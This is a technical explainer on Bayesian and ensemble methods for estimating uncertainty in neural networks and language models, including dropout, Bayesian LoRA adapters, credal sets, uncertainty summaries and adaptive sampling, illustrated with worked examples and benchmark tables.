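Frictionless motion would leave H unchanged, so the last step only corrects for errors from simulating the motion in finite steps. Momentum carries the ball far from where it started, so successive draws are less alike than they would be if the weights moved at random.

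The second step is why the method takes so much computation. Ordinary training estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the slope over the full training set at every small step. This is why Izmailov and colleagues used the method only as a reference. A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference used such a reference, computed on hundreds of processors, and ranked entries by how closely their predictions matched it. An ensemble of networks trained with an early version of IVON won.

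### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

A deep ensemble is a set of M copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. The user runs each input through all of them and reports the average and range of their answers, which takes no new mathematics. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, an ensemble of five reached 93.6%, better than any single network that Shen and colleagues trained. Training, storage and prediction each require M times the resources needed for one network.

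Researchers disagree about what these M answers represent. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, write that an ensemble in principle samples weights from the true posterior. In the bootstrap, each member trains on a randomly altered version of the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that statisticians usually class this method as frequentist, although it can approximate a posterior. They object that it offers no effective way to include a prior.

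An example with one unknown number, θ, suggests that the claim about the true posterior is too strong. Suppose the prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement with noise variance 1 gives 3. The posterior then has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. Ordinary training with weight decay minimises (3 − θ)² + θ², so every ensemble member ends up at 1.5, whatever its starting point, and the ensemble has no spread. Neural networks do end up in different places, because their loss has many minima. But nothing in the training makes the share of members that reach a minimum equal to its posterior probability.

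Osband and colleagues repair the ensemble by adding a random prior function to each member k, which is a second network pₖ whose random weights never change during training. The member outputs the sum fₖ(x) + pₖ(x), and training adjusts only fₖ so that the sum fits a noisy copy of the data. Near the training examples, fₖ learns to cancel pₖ, so the members give similar outputs. Far from those examples, training doesn't force fₖ to cancel pₖ, so the members' outputs differ because their fixed networks differ.

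In the example, each member draws a fixed value θ̃ from the prior and a noisy measurement ỹ from a bell curve around 3 with variance 1. It then chooses θ to minimise (ỹ − θ̃ − θ)² + θ², and its answer θ̃ + θ is (ỹ + θ̃)/2. Over many members, the answers have mean 1.5 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as the posterior. Osband and colleagues prove the match for all linear models with Gaussian noise. For neural networks, this result only motivates the method. The spread far from the data depends on the scale of the random networks, which the user picks.

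Random prior functions were developed for agents that learn by trial and error. If an agent has never received a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero everywhere, so the agent has no reason to explore. With random prior functions, the members predict different values for places the agent has not visited.

### Networks that output a range in one pass

An evidential network needs only one pass because it is trained to output a whole distribution over probabilities. With two classes, this can be a Beta distribution, as in the counting example. An output of 4 for melanoma and 8 for harmless mole represents the posterior after three events in ten trials, while 301 and 701 represent the posterior after 300 events in 1,000 trials.

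The main objection is that the training data don't show how much evidence a model should report. In the counting example, the number of trials determined the width of the range. A training photograph has only a label, melanoma or not, which doesn't show whether "ten trials" or "1,000 trials" would be the right amount. The loss function and its settings therefore largely determine the width. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark on the ImageNet photograph collection in which models set aside the images they were least certain about. Two evidential methods did worse at this than a single ordinary network. They were also among the worst at recognising images unlike the training data, a task on which deep ensembles clearly beat the single network.

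Other one-pass networks output lower and upper probabilities. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes an interval network and a random-set network, which can also assign weight to groups of classes. If the random-set network assigns 0.3 to melanoma, 0.5 to mole and 0.2 to "melanoma or mole", the probability of melanoma lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Manchingal reports that this network is more robust than traditional approaches and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The labels still name single classes, so the question of what determines the width of the range applies to these networks too.

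The table compares the computing resources each of these methods needs, where T is the number of passes and M is the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Training, compared with one ordinary network | Extra storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | the same | none | T passes |
| Bayes by Backprop | the same to several times as long, depending on draws per step | one number per weight | T passes |
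| IVON | about the same | one number per weight | T passes |
| Laplace, last layer | the same, plus a run through the data | curvature of one layer | one pass, then random scores |
| Laplace, all layers | the same, plus a run through the data | curvature of every layer | one pass and a gradient per class, then random scores |
| SWAG | some additional training | spread of the recorded weights | T passes |
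| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | up to tens of thousands of runs through the data per draw | T sets of weights | T passes |
| Deep ensemble | M times | M − 1 more networks | M passes |
| Evidential network | about the same | almost none | one pass |

### Why dropout fits language models poorly

A large language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, and it produces text by choosing one token after another. Developers often train these models without dropout, because a model trained on most of its text only once is unlikely to overfit. Users can still switch dropout on at prediction time, but the justification for the resulting range assumes that the model was trained with dropout. Otherwise, the range shows only how much the predictions change when some of the model's units are randomly switched off.

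A model in this situation still gives different answers in different passes. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) forced a dropout rate of 0.1 on two older language models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, and ran three passes on each of 500 texts. The results differed between passes on every text, and the probability of the most likely token moved by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. The spread therefore did not collapse to zero, but this does not show that it is larger where the model has learned less. The study used the spread only to compare a large model with a smaller one.

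Applying dropout masks at prediction time can also greatly reduce accuracy. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 language models with up to 355 million weights to judge statements true or false. With a dropout rate of 0.1 at prediction time, accuracy fell in ten of them. One model dropped from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. A rate of 0.1 is typical for training such models, so the problem is not limited to models trained without dropout. However, Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately, and averaging the probabilities first might have recovered some of the loss. The test also had only 200 items, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

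Repeated passes through a large model take a lot of compute, even when they work. A faster version of Monte Carlo dropout runs the early layers once, stores their output and repeats only the last layers with new dropout masks. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested this version with 50 passes in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*. Using a single softmax output was still about ten times faster, and its calibration was similar.

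### Bayesian adapters

Most recent work makes only a small part of the language model Bayesian. It builds on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model for a particular task. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With the usual rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. These two matrices form an adapter. Many versions also multiply BA by a constant. In Llama-2-7B, the adapters contain about six million weights, compared with the model's seven billion.

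Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, give good reasons to focus on fine-tuning. Developers train the original model on enormous amounts of text, and its probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. Fine-tuning often uses a few thousand examples or fewer and tends to make the model overconfident. Samplawski and colleagues found an extreme case on MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%, while the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily, rose from 1.7 to 4.8.

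A Bayesian adapter treats A and B as uncertain and W₀ as known, so the range covers only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. If the original model learned something false from its training text, all passes share the mistake.

In **Laplace-LoRA**, Yang and colleagues train an adapter as usual, fit a bell curve around it with KFAC and draw random scores from the linear version of the model. One of the two KFAC factors for each adapter matrix would be as large as W₀, so they compress it. Computing the curvature added only 1 to 5% to the memory needed for training. Prediction is harder. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the method for needing gradients from the whole model for every new input. Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use at prediction time grew much faster with model size than the other methods'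 did.

**BLoB** (2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to adapters. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of A, but a single value for each entry of B. Each pass draws a new A. ScalaBL, from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, learns bell curves for only r numbers per adapter, where r is the rank. With a rank of 8, eight random numbers per adapter generate all the variation between passes.

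**Training-free methods** start from an already trained adapter. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to the adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a chosen dataset within a set tolerance. This is convenient, but a more generous tolerance gives wider ranges for the same model and data.

Markov chain Monte Carlo has been little used for large language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) describes it as requiring too much computation even for the adapter weights alone. Sommer and Rügamer's newer samplers can handle millions of weights, about as many as an adapter has, but each gradient still has to be computed through the billions of fixed weights in the rest of the model.

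*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same curvature approximations directly to a trained language model, without adapters or fine-tuning. All these methods need access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models do not have.

### Accuracy, calibration and cost

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) present another method that learns a distribution over adapter weights, and compare it with earlier methods. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on the small version of WinoGrande, in which a model picks one of two words to complete a sentence. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy. Times are multiples of an ordinary adapter's, measured on a larger version of the same task.

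| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 68.0 | 30.8 | 2.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.0 | 12.8 | 0.68 | not given | not given |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66.7 | 29.5 | 2.54 | 4 | 4 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 56.5 | 21.8 | 1.40 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer | 66.9 | 11.6 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
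| Laplace-LoRA, all layers | 66.9 | 7.8 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 69.1 | 9.4 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9 | 4.9 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Monte Carlo dropout barely improves on the ordinary adapter, even though the adapter here was trained with dropout. Training takes four times as long, probably because Lin and colleagues used several dropout masks per example instead of the standard one.

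Temperature scaling is the baseline for comparing the other methods. It divides all scores by one constant, chosen on held-out examples, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It needs only one pass and gives no range, but it removes more than half of the calibration error, and its negative log-likelihood is close to the best and better than Bayesian-LoRA's. Bayesian-LoRA's lead in calibration error is hard to interpret because most of the figures for the older methods are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2023, and so don't come from a new comparison. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which makes a model less confident even without a posterior.

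BLoB's prediction time is for four passes, but its accuracy and calibration figures are for ten. If time grows in proportion to the number of passes, achieving the calibration in the table takes about 16 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

The benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues is the broadest test so far. It covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, including some that accept images. On the question sets that earlier papers used, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB and the training-free method. Samplawski and colleagues explain that models have little to learn from many of these sets. On one collection of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so it added little knowledge to be uncertain about. The Bayesian methods did better than an ordinary adapter when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the set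 grew.

They then added heavy noise to medical images. Ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while most Bayesian ones became much less confident. Temperature scaling again did nearly as well.

Bayesian adapters helped most clearly in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. Training began with ten labelled examples and added ten more in each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better negative log-likelihood than the ordinary adapter. The best was ScalaBL, which Samplawski and colleagues had developed themselves. This test is unusual because it uses the disagreement between passes as well as their average. But the ordinary adapter also chose its examples by a different rule, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using the disagreement.

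They advise using temperature scaling if the goal is only a well-calibrated classifier and held-out examples are available. The case for a Bayesian adapter is strongest when the original model has learned little about the task and few training examples are available.

### Multiple choice and free text

Nearly all these tests use multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Yang and colleagues, whose procedure most later papers follow, read only the model's scores for the tokens A, B, C and D, or for True and False. This turns the language model into a classifier with a few fixed classes. Each pass gives a probability for B, so the range for B is as easy to define as the range for melanoma.

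Free text has no fixed list of possible answers. "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different sequences of tokens, so the probability of the answer Paris is a sum over every wording that expresses it, and nobody can list them all. The probability of one exact wording mostly reflects its length. If one pass gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.90 and another gives each 0.85, the whole sentence gets 0.12 in the first pass and 0.04 in the second. This threefold difference is only weak evidence about whether the sentence is true.

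A language model can also give different answers to the same question even with fixed weights, because it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Asking it ten times and counting the answers therefore does not measure model uncertainty. If the weights vary too, the passes soon produce different texts, and their later tokens can no longer be matched up and compared.

One solution is to give every pass the same text and compare the probabilities token by token. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) does this with 100 dropout passes. It subtracts the average uncertainty of the single passes from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which leaves the uncertainty due to disagreement between passes. Lin and colleagues also evaluated token probabilities on Wikipedia text, and they measured the calibration of a model's written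 reasoning on a set of mathematical problems. For a model with 14 billion weights, the calibration error fell from 12.2 to 5.8 and the share of correct final answers rose from 49.8% to 51.1%. For one with 30 billion, the error fell from 9.0 to 6.3 and accuracy hardly changed.

A range for a token's probability still doesn't measure uncertainty about a claim. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "the" as the next word when both lead to the same fact, or it may give every word of a false sentence a high probability. To get a range for a claim, a user can fix the answer first and then ask the model in every pass whether it is correct. The probability of "yes" has a well-defined range, but this again reduces free text to a two-choice question.

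## How are repeated passes turned into a range, and how many passes are enough?

Whichever method produces them, the passes for one input are a list of probabilities. Suppose a dropout network gives one photograph these ten probabilities of melanoma:

0.62, 0.71, 0.55, 0.80, 0.47, 0.69, 0.58, 0.75, 0.66, 0.51

The probabilities have a mean of 0.634, a standard deviation of 0.107, and a standard error of the mean of 0.034. There are several ways to turn them into a range.

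| Type of range | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | keep every pass | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| 95% percentile range | cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Standard deviation band | mean plus or minus two standard deviations | 0.42 to 0.85 |

The percentile range hardly differs from the lowest-to-highest range here. Because 2.5% of ten passes is only a quarter of a pass, the software interpolates between the two lowest values and between the two highest. The band is wider because it estimates where rarer passes would fall. This works if the passes roughly follow a bell curve, but they usually don't near 0 or 1. With a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the band would reach 1.03, above the maximum possible probability of 1.

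### What more passes change

If the passes follow a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, running more of them would typically give the following results.

| Passes | Standard error of the mean | Lowest to highest | 95% percentile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.47 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.37 to 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.29 to 0.98 | 0.43 to 0.84 |

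With more passes, the standard error shrinks, but the standard deviation stays near 0.107 and the percentile range settles. The lowest-to-highest range can't narrow, because each new pass either falls inside it or extends it.

The share of a network's possible passes that falls between the lowest and highest probability depends, on average, only on the number of passes, whether or not the probabilities follow a bell curve. After ten passes, the eleventh is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so it has a 2 in 11 chance of being the new lowest or highest. A lowest-to-highest range from ten passes therefore covers, on average, 82% of the passes the network could produce. With 100 passes the figure is 98%, and with a deep ensemble of five networks it is 67%. Two papers that both report "the lowest and highest probability" may therefore describe quite different ranges, so readers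 need to know how many passes each used.

Recommendations about the number of passes mostly concern the average. *Vector Quantized Bayesian Neural Network Inference for Data Streams* (2019) found that the log loss of a dropout network on the CamVid road scenes improved up to 30 passes, with little difference between 30 and 50. Grefsrud and colleagues compared means and standard deviations from 50 and 500 passes and saw no significant difference. The ends of a percentile range are harder to estimate because few passes fall near them. For a bell curve, the estimate of the 2.5th percentile is about 2.7 times as noisy as that of the mean, so it needs about seven times as many passes for the same precision, perhaps 200 if 30 are enough for the average.

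Many studies use far fewer passes. The standard deviation from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, which is tolerable for ranking inputs by uncertainty but poor for reporting a range to a doctor.

### From ranges to a credal set

With two classes, the range for one fixes the range for the other. If the range for melanoma is 0.47 to 0.80, the range for harmless mole is 0.20 to 0.53. With three or more classes, the ranges constrain one another less tightly, and a user needs to know which combinations of probabilities the ranges allow.

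Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) proposed a credal wrapper in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It takes the lowest and highest probability for each class over the passes and treats every distribution that stays within these limits and sums to one as plausible. Together, these distributions form a credal set. The wrapper needs no new training, so it can be added to dropout, a deep ensemble or any other method that gives several predictions.

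They illustrate it with three weather forecasts:

| Forecast | Rain | Sun | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Range | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

Each forecast sums to one and lies within the limits, so the lower limits sum to at most one and the upper limits to at least one. The set is therefore never empty. But it also contains distributions that no mixture of the forecasts could produce, because taking each class separately discards the information about which values occurred together. For example, rain 0.1, sun 0.6 and cloud 0.3 respects all three ranges. Only the second forecast puts rain as low as 0.1, so a mixture would have to consist of that forecast alone, and it gives sun 0.2.

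The software from Hofman and colleagues includes a tighter set, which contains only weighted averages of the predictions. Users can first drop the predictions furthest from the mean, so that one outlying ensemble member does not widen the set. In their benchmark, Hofman and colleagues kept every prediction because earlier work had found that this worked best.

Some decision rules use the whole set, but a classifier that must name one class usually reduces it to a single distribution first. Wang and colleagues use the intersection probability, which moves every class the same fraction α of the way from its lower limit to its upper one:

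α = (1 − sum of lower limits) / (sum of upper limits − sum of lower limits)

In the weather example α is (1 − 0.4)/(2.0 − 0.4), or 0.375, which gives rain 0.33, sun 0.29 and cloud 0.39. The plain averages are 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37, so little changes. With two classes α is always one half, so the intersection probability is the midpoint of the range. For the ten melanoma passes that is 0.635, almost exactly the mean. However, a single pass can move the intersection probability a long way. If nine passes gave 0.1 and one gave 0.9, the mean would be 0.18 and the midpoint 0.50. Wang and colleagues argue that a user of ranges has no grounds for favouring one class over another, and they report lower calibration error than with averaging on artificially corrupted photographs.

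### Summaries in one number

To sort thousands of photographs by how uncertain the network is, software needs one number for each. The width of the range is the simplest, and for the ten passes it is 0.33. The most common summary is mutual information, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where the sum runs over the classes. For two classes it is 1 bit at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single passes. For the ten passes it is 0.948 − 0.915, or 0.033 bits.

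In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) proposed label-wise variance instead. They take the variance of each class's probability over the passes and add up the variances. This extends the counting example's split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty to any number of classes. For the ten passes, each class has a variance of 0.0103 (dividing by ten, as in their formula), and the sum is 0.021.

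| Passes | Average | Mutual information (bits) | Label-wise variance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten melanoma passes | 0.634 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many passes, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same average, but all three summaries differ between them. In the second row, the two settings of the weights give fairly confident but opposite predictions, while in the third both give a probability of 50%.

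Sale and colleagues explain that mutual information is the amount by which expected log loss would fall if we learned the correct weights, and label-wise variance is the corresponding fall in expected squared error. Both interpretations assume that the passes come from the exact posterior.

They disagree about the importance of a given spread. Passes of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.029 bits, while passes of 0.01 and 0.21, which are just as far apart, have 0.089. An approximation in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) shows why. Expanding the entropy to second order around the average gives

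mutual information ≈ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × Σ (variance of class k / average probability of class k)

so the same variance counts for more when a class is rare. For the ten passes the formula gives 0.032 bits, close to the exact 0.033. Label-wise variance is 0.02 for both pairs.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) regard this as one of several incoherencies in mutual information, because they think model uncertainty should depend on how far the passes spread and not on where they lie. That seems too strict as a general rule. A cancer risk that may be 1% or 21% arguably leaves a doctor in more doubt about what to do than one that may be 40% or 60%. Which of the two summaries to use depends partly on which errors matter.

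They also require that model uncertainty be greatest when every probability is equally plausible, as in the last row of the table. Mutual information fails this test, since passes of 0.9 and 0.1 score higher. The table shows that label-wise variance fails it too, although *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts variance, arguing that it avoids such failures. Sale and colleagues prove only that variance meets the requirement for total uncertainty, and they call the requirement itself controversial. The 2026 paper is also mistaken in faulting mutual information for not growing when passes spread further around an unchanged mean. Entropy is a concave function, so spreading the passes lowers their average entropy without changing the entropy of the mean, and mutual information, which is the difference between the two, grows.

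Label-wise variance is useful in practice because it gives a separate uncertainty for each class. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on body scans of patients with melanoma, lung cancer, lymphoma or no malignant lesion. For one patient, the networks agreed about melanoma but disagreed about lung cancer and lymphoma, so it would make sense to label more scans of those two diseases next. As an overall score, variance performed about the same as mutual information in their tests.

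### Distributions and sets compared

The credal wrapper did well in its first tests. Wang and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often an unfamiliar image, a photograph of a house number, got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. Mutual information reached 89.6% with three ensemble members and 91.3% with 25, while the credal set reached 92.0% and 95.8%. More members improved the credal set's result even though they widened every range, because this measure depends only on the order of the scores. Wang and colleagues scored the set by its entropy difference, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy of any distribution in the set, so the gain over mutual information could come from either the set or the score.

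Two years later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They treated the same passes both as a distribution, with equal weight on each pass, and as a credal set with class-wise limits, so differences in accuracy between networks could not affect the result. They summarized each form in three ways.

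The measures for the distribution were mutual information, label-wise variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the passes lie from a central prediction. With two classes, the centre is the median, and the ten melanoma passes lie 0.088 from it on average. The measures for the set were the entropy difference, the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. The Hartley measure reflects how much probability the set assigns to a group of classes without dividing it among them, and gives larger groups more weight. Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the lower and upper probability of any group. With two classes, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the range.

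The comparison covered six kinds of model, including Monte Carlo dropout and Gaussian weights with ten passes each, a deep ensemble of five, and three ensembles of four that need less computation. The team trained each kind ten times per setting and used 14 benchmarks. One task was selective prediction, in which the software sets aside the most uncertain inputs. The score is the accuracy on the rest, averaged over every possible share set aside. The other task was again to recognise unfamiliar images. The table shows part of the results. The tissue slides came from hospitals whose scanners produced none of the training images. Except in the dropout column, the figures are averages over the six kinds of model.

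| Summary | Form | Selective prediction, tissue slides | Detecting house numbers | Detecting house numbers, dropout only | Detecting unfamiliar ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | distribution | 0.964 | 0.766 | 0.729 | 0.869 |
| Label-wise variance | distribution | 0.967 | 0.769 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| Wasserstein distance | distribution | 0.968 | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.882 |
| Entropy difference | set | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.751 | 0.852 |
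| Generalized Hartley | set | 0.968 | 0.830 | 0.807 | 0.886 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | set | 0.968 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.877 |

Neither form was best in every evaluation. The Wasserstein distance, which uses the distribution, ranked highest for selective prediction, and the Hartley measure, which uses the set, was usually best at detecting unfamiliar images. On the tissue slides, the Wasserstein distance scored better than every other summary in all six kinds of model, but it differed from the Hartley measure by only 0.0003, which is too small to matter in a hospital. The choice of summary made more difference than the choice of form. For house numbers, the best summaries of the two forms differed by 0.013, while the best and worst summaries of the same form differed by about 0.05.

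The results also qualify the earlier success of the credal wrapper. The entropy difference again did better than mutual information for house numbers, but it did worse for ships and came last in most of the tests. One reason is that ranges of very different widths can have the same entropy difference. The ten melanoma passes gave a range of 0.47 to 0.80, which has an entropy difference of 0.28 bits. A range of 0.20 to 0.80 is almost twice as wide but has the same entropy difference, because both ranges include 0.5 and reach 0.80. Even so, the entropy difference was the best of the six measures when networks trained on pictures of clothing had to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar.

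Computation also limits the choice of measure. The Hartley measure has to be computed over every group of classes, which means 1,024 for ten classes and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The entropy difference requires an optimisation for each input. In the 2024 paper, the entropy difference took 109 seconds per photograph with 100 classes, against 0.007 seconds for mutual information. Merging all but the 19 most likely classes into one cut this to 11 seconds.

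The 2026 comparison built every set from four to ten predictions, so it does not show how class-wise limits behave with hundreds of passes. Both of its tasks also test only whether uncertain inputs rank above certain ones, and a summary can rank inputs perfectly even if none of the ranges contains the true probability.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed number of passes wastes computation on easy inputs and may be too small for hard ones. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, let the number depend on the input and on what the user wants to know. After each pass they update a lower and an upper bound on the average probability of every class, and they stop according to one of three rules:

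- To name the most likely class, stop when the leading class's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others.
- To report all the probabilities, stop when every average is certain to within a chosen error, such as 0.02.
- To compare with a threshold, stop when some class's lower bound reaches it or when all the upper bounds are below it.

Ordinary confidence intervals would not be valid here. A 95% interval misses the true average 5% of the time if the user looks once, but a user who looks after every pass and stops at the first convenient result has many chances to be misled. Denoodt and Hess therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average simultaneously with at least 95% probability. Their proofs for the three rules follow directly from this property.

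For the ten melanoma passes, an ordinary 95% interval for the average runs from 0.56 to 0.71. Because the whole interval is above 0.5, someone who checked it only once could name melanoma as the more likely class, but could not say whether the average exceeds 0.6. A confidence sequence has wider intervals, so it might need more passes even to show that melanoma is more likely. Individual passes below 0.5, such as 0.47, do not prevent a decision, because the rules concern only the average.

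Denoodt and Hess tested the first rule on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used a Laplace approximation instead of dropout, allowed at most 200 passes per photograph, and compared the results with the average of 1,000 separate passes. The rule used 48.6 passes on average and gave the same class as the 1,000-pass average for 99.8% of photographs. Matching that with a fixed number of passes required 136 per photograph. Half the photographs needed 24 passes or fewer, and a quarter needed at least 183. For 10.1% of photographs, the rule had not reached a decision after 200 passes, so the software returned its best guess without a guarantee.

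The saving in time was smaller than the saving in passes, because computing the bounds also takes time. With the adaptive rule, a prediction took 0.253 seconds on average, compared with 0.566 for 136 passes. Thirty fixed passes took only 0.125 seconds and already agreed with the reference 98.4% of the time, so the adaptive rule took twice as long and changed the answer for about 14 photographs in 1,000. These tend to be near ties, where the model gives the classes almost equal probabilities. The saving might be even smaller with dropout, because stopping early saves less time when many masks run in parallel.

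None of the three rules shows when the ends of a probability range have stabilized. The bounds cannot replace the range because, like the standard error, they shrink as more passes are run.

The guarantee also covers only sampling error, the difference between the average of the passes so far and the average of infinitely many passes through the same approximate posterior. The reference in the CIFAR-100 test came from the same model, so 99.8% agreement means that the answers almost always matched the model's own final answers. Denoodt and Hess started from a network that labels 79% of test photographs correctly. If its posterior favours the wrong class for a photograph, more passes only make the software more likely to name that class.

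## Does the spread of dropout passes show what the network does not know?

Researchers often treat the spread of dropout passes as a measure of model uncertainty. For example, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies Monte Carlo dropout to a network that separates real astronomical detections from false ones, and calls the variance across the passes "epistemic".

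Model uncertainty should fall as data accumulate and rise for inputs unlike the training data, whether those inputs lie outside the range of the data or in gaps between groups of examples. The spread of predictions across dropout passes comes from random masks, and someone usually sets the dropout rate by hand, so it is not obvious that the spread behaves in either way.

### Copying every training example

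In 2018 Osband and colleagues argued that the spread does not fall as data accumulate. Suppose someone duplicates every training example. Dropout training minimises the average loss over examples and masks, plus a weight-decay penalty. Duplication does not change the average, so the same weights still minimise the total. If the dropout rate also stays the same, the passes have the same distribution as before. The argument holds for any network, any loss and any number of copies.

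A posterior would narrow if the data were copied a hundred times, because 3 events in ten trials would become 300 in 1,000, which gave a much narrower range in the counting example. Osband and colleagues admit that their argument is "somewhat contrived", and a statistician who knew about the copying would rightly ignore the copies. But new examples from the same source affect the average loss in much the same way. Once the training set is large, adding more of them hardly changes the average, so the best weights and the spread hardly change either. Ten times as many photographs could therefore leave the ranges as wide as they were.

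The usual reply is that weight decay should not stay fixed as the dataset grows. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, its strength λ must shrink to keep the prior fixed, as Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Doubling the data then halves λ, which changes the optimal weights. The spread can therefore change if users follow the derivation, but it does not necessarily shrink.

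### A network simple enough to solve

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for a network with one layer of K units. Its output is the sum of the weights of the units that survive the mask, and it only has to learn one number, the mean ȳ of the training outcomes. Training gives every unit the same weight, and the variance of the passes becomes

variance = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

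where p is the dropout rate. The formula contains neither the number of examples nor the noise in the outcomes. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 units and 3,200 outcomes that averaged 10. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the exact posterior for the mean under a flat prior, which is the noise divided by √3,200.

| Dropout rate | Noise in the outcomes | Spread from the formula | Measured spread | Exact posterior |
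|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Ten times as much noise makes the exact posterior ten times as wide but barely changes the spread of the dropout passes. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly doubles that spread on the same data.

Verdoja and Kyrki left out weight decay, but it is easy to add. It shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the average output and the standard deviation shrink together, and their ratio stays at

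standard deviation / average output = √( p / ((1 − p)K) )

If the weight decay λ falls as data accumulate, the weights in this network grow slightly and the spread widens slightly, when it should narrow.

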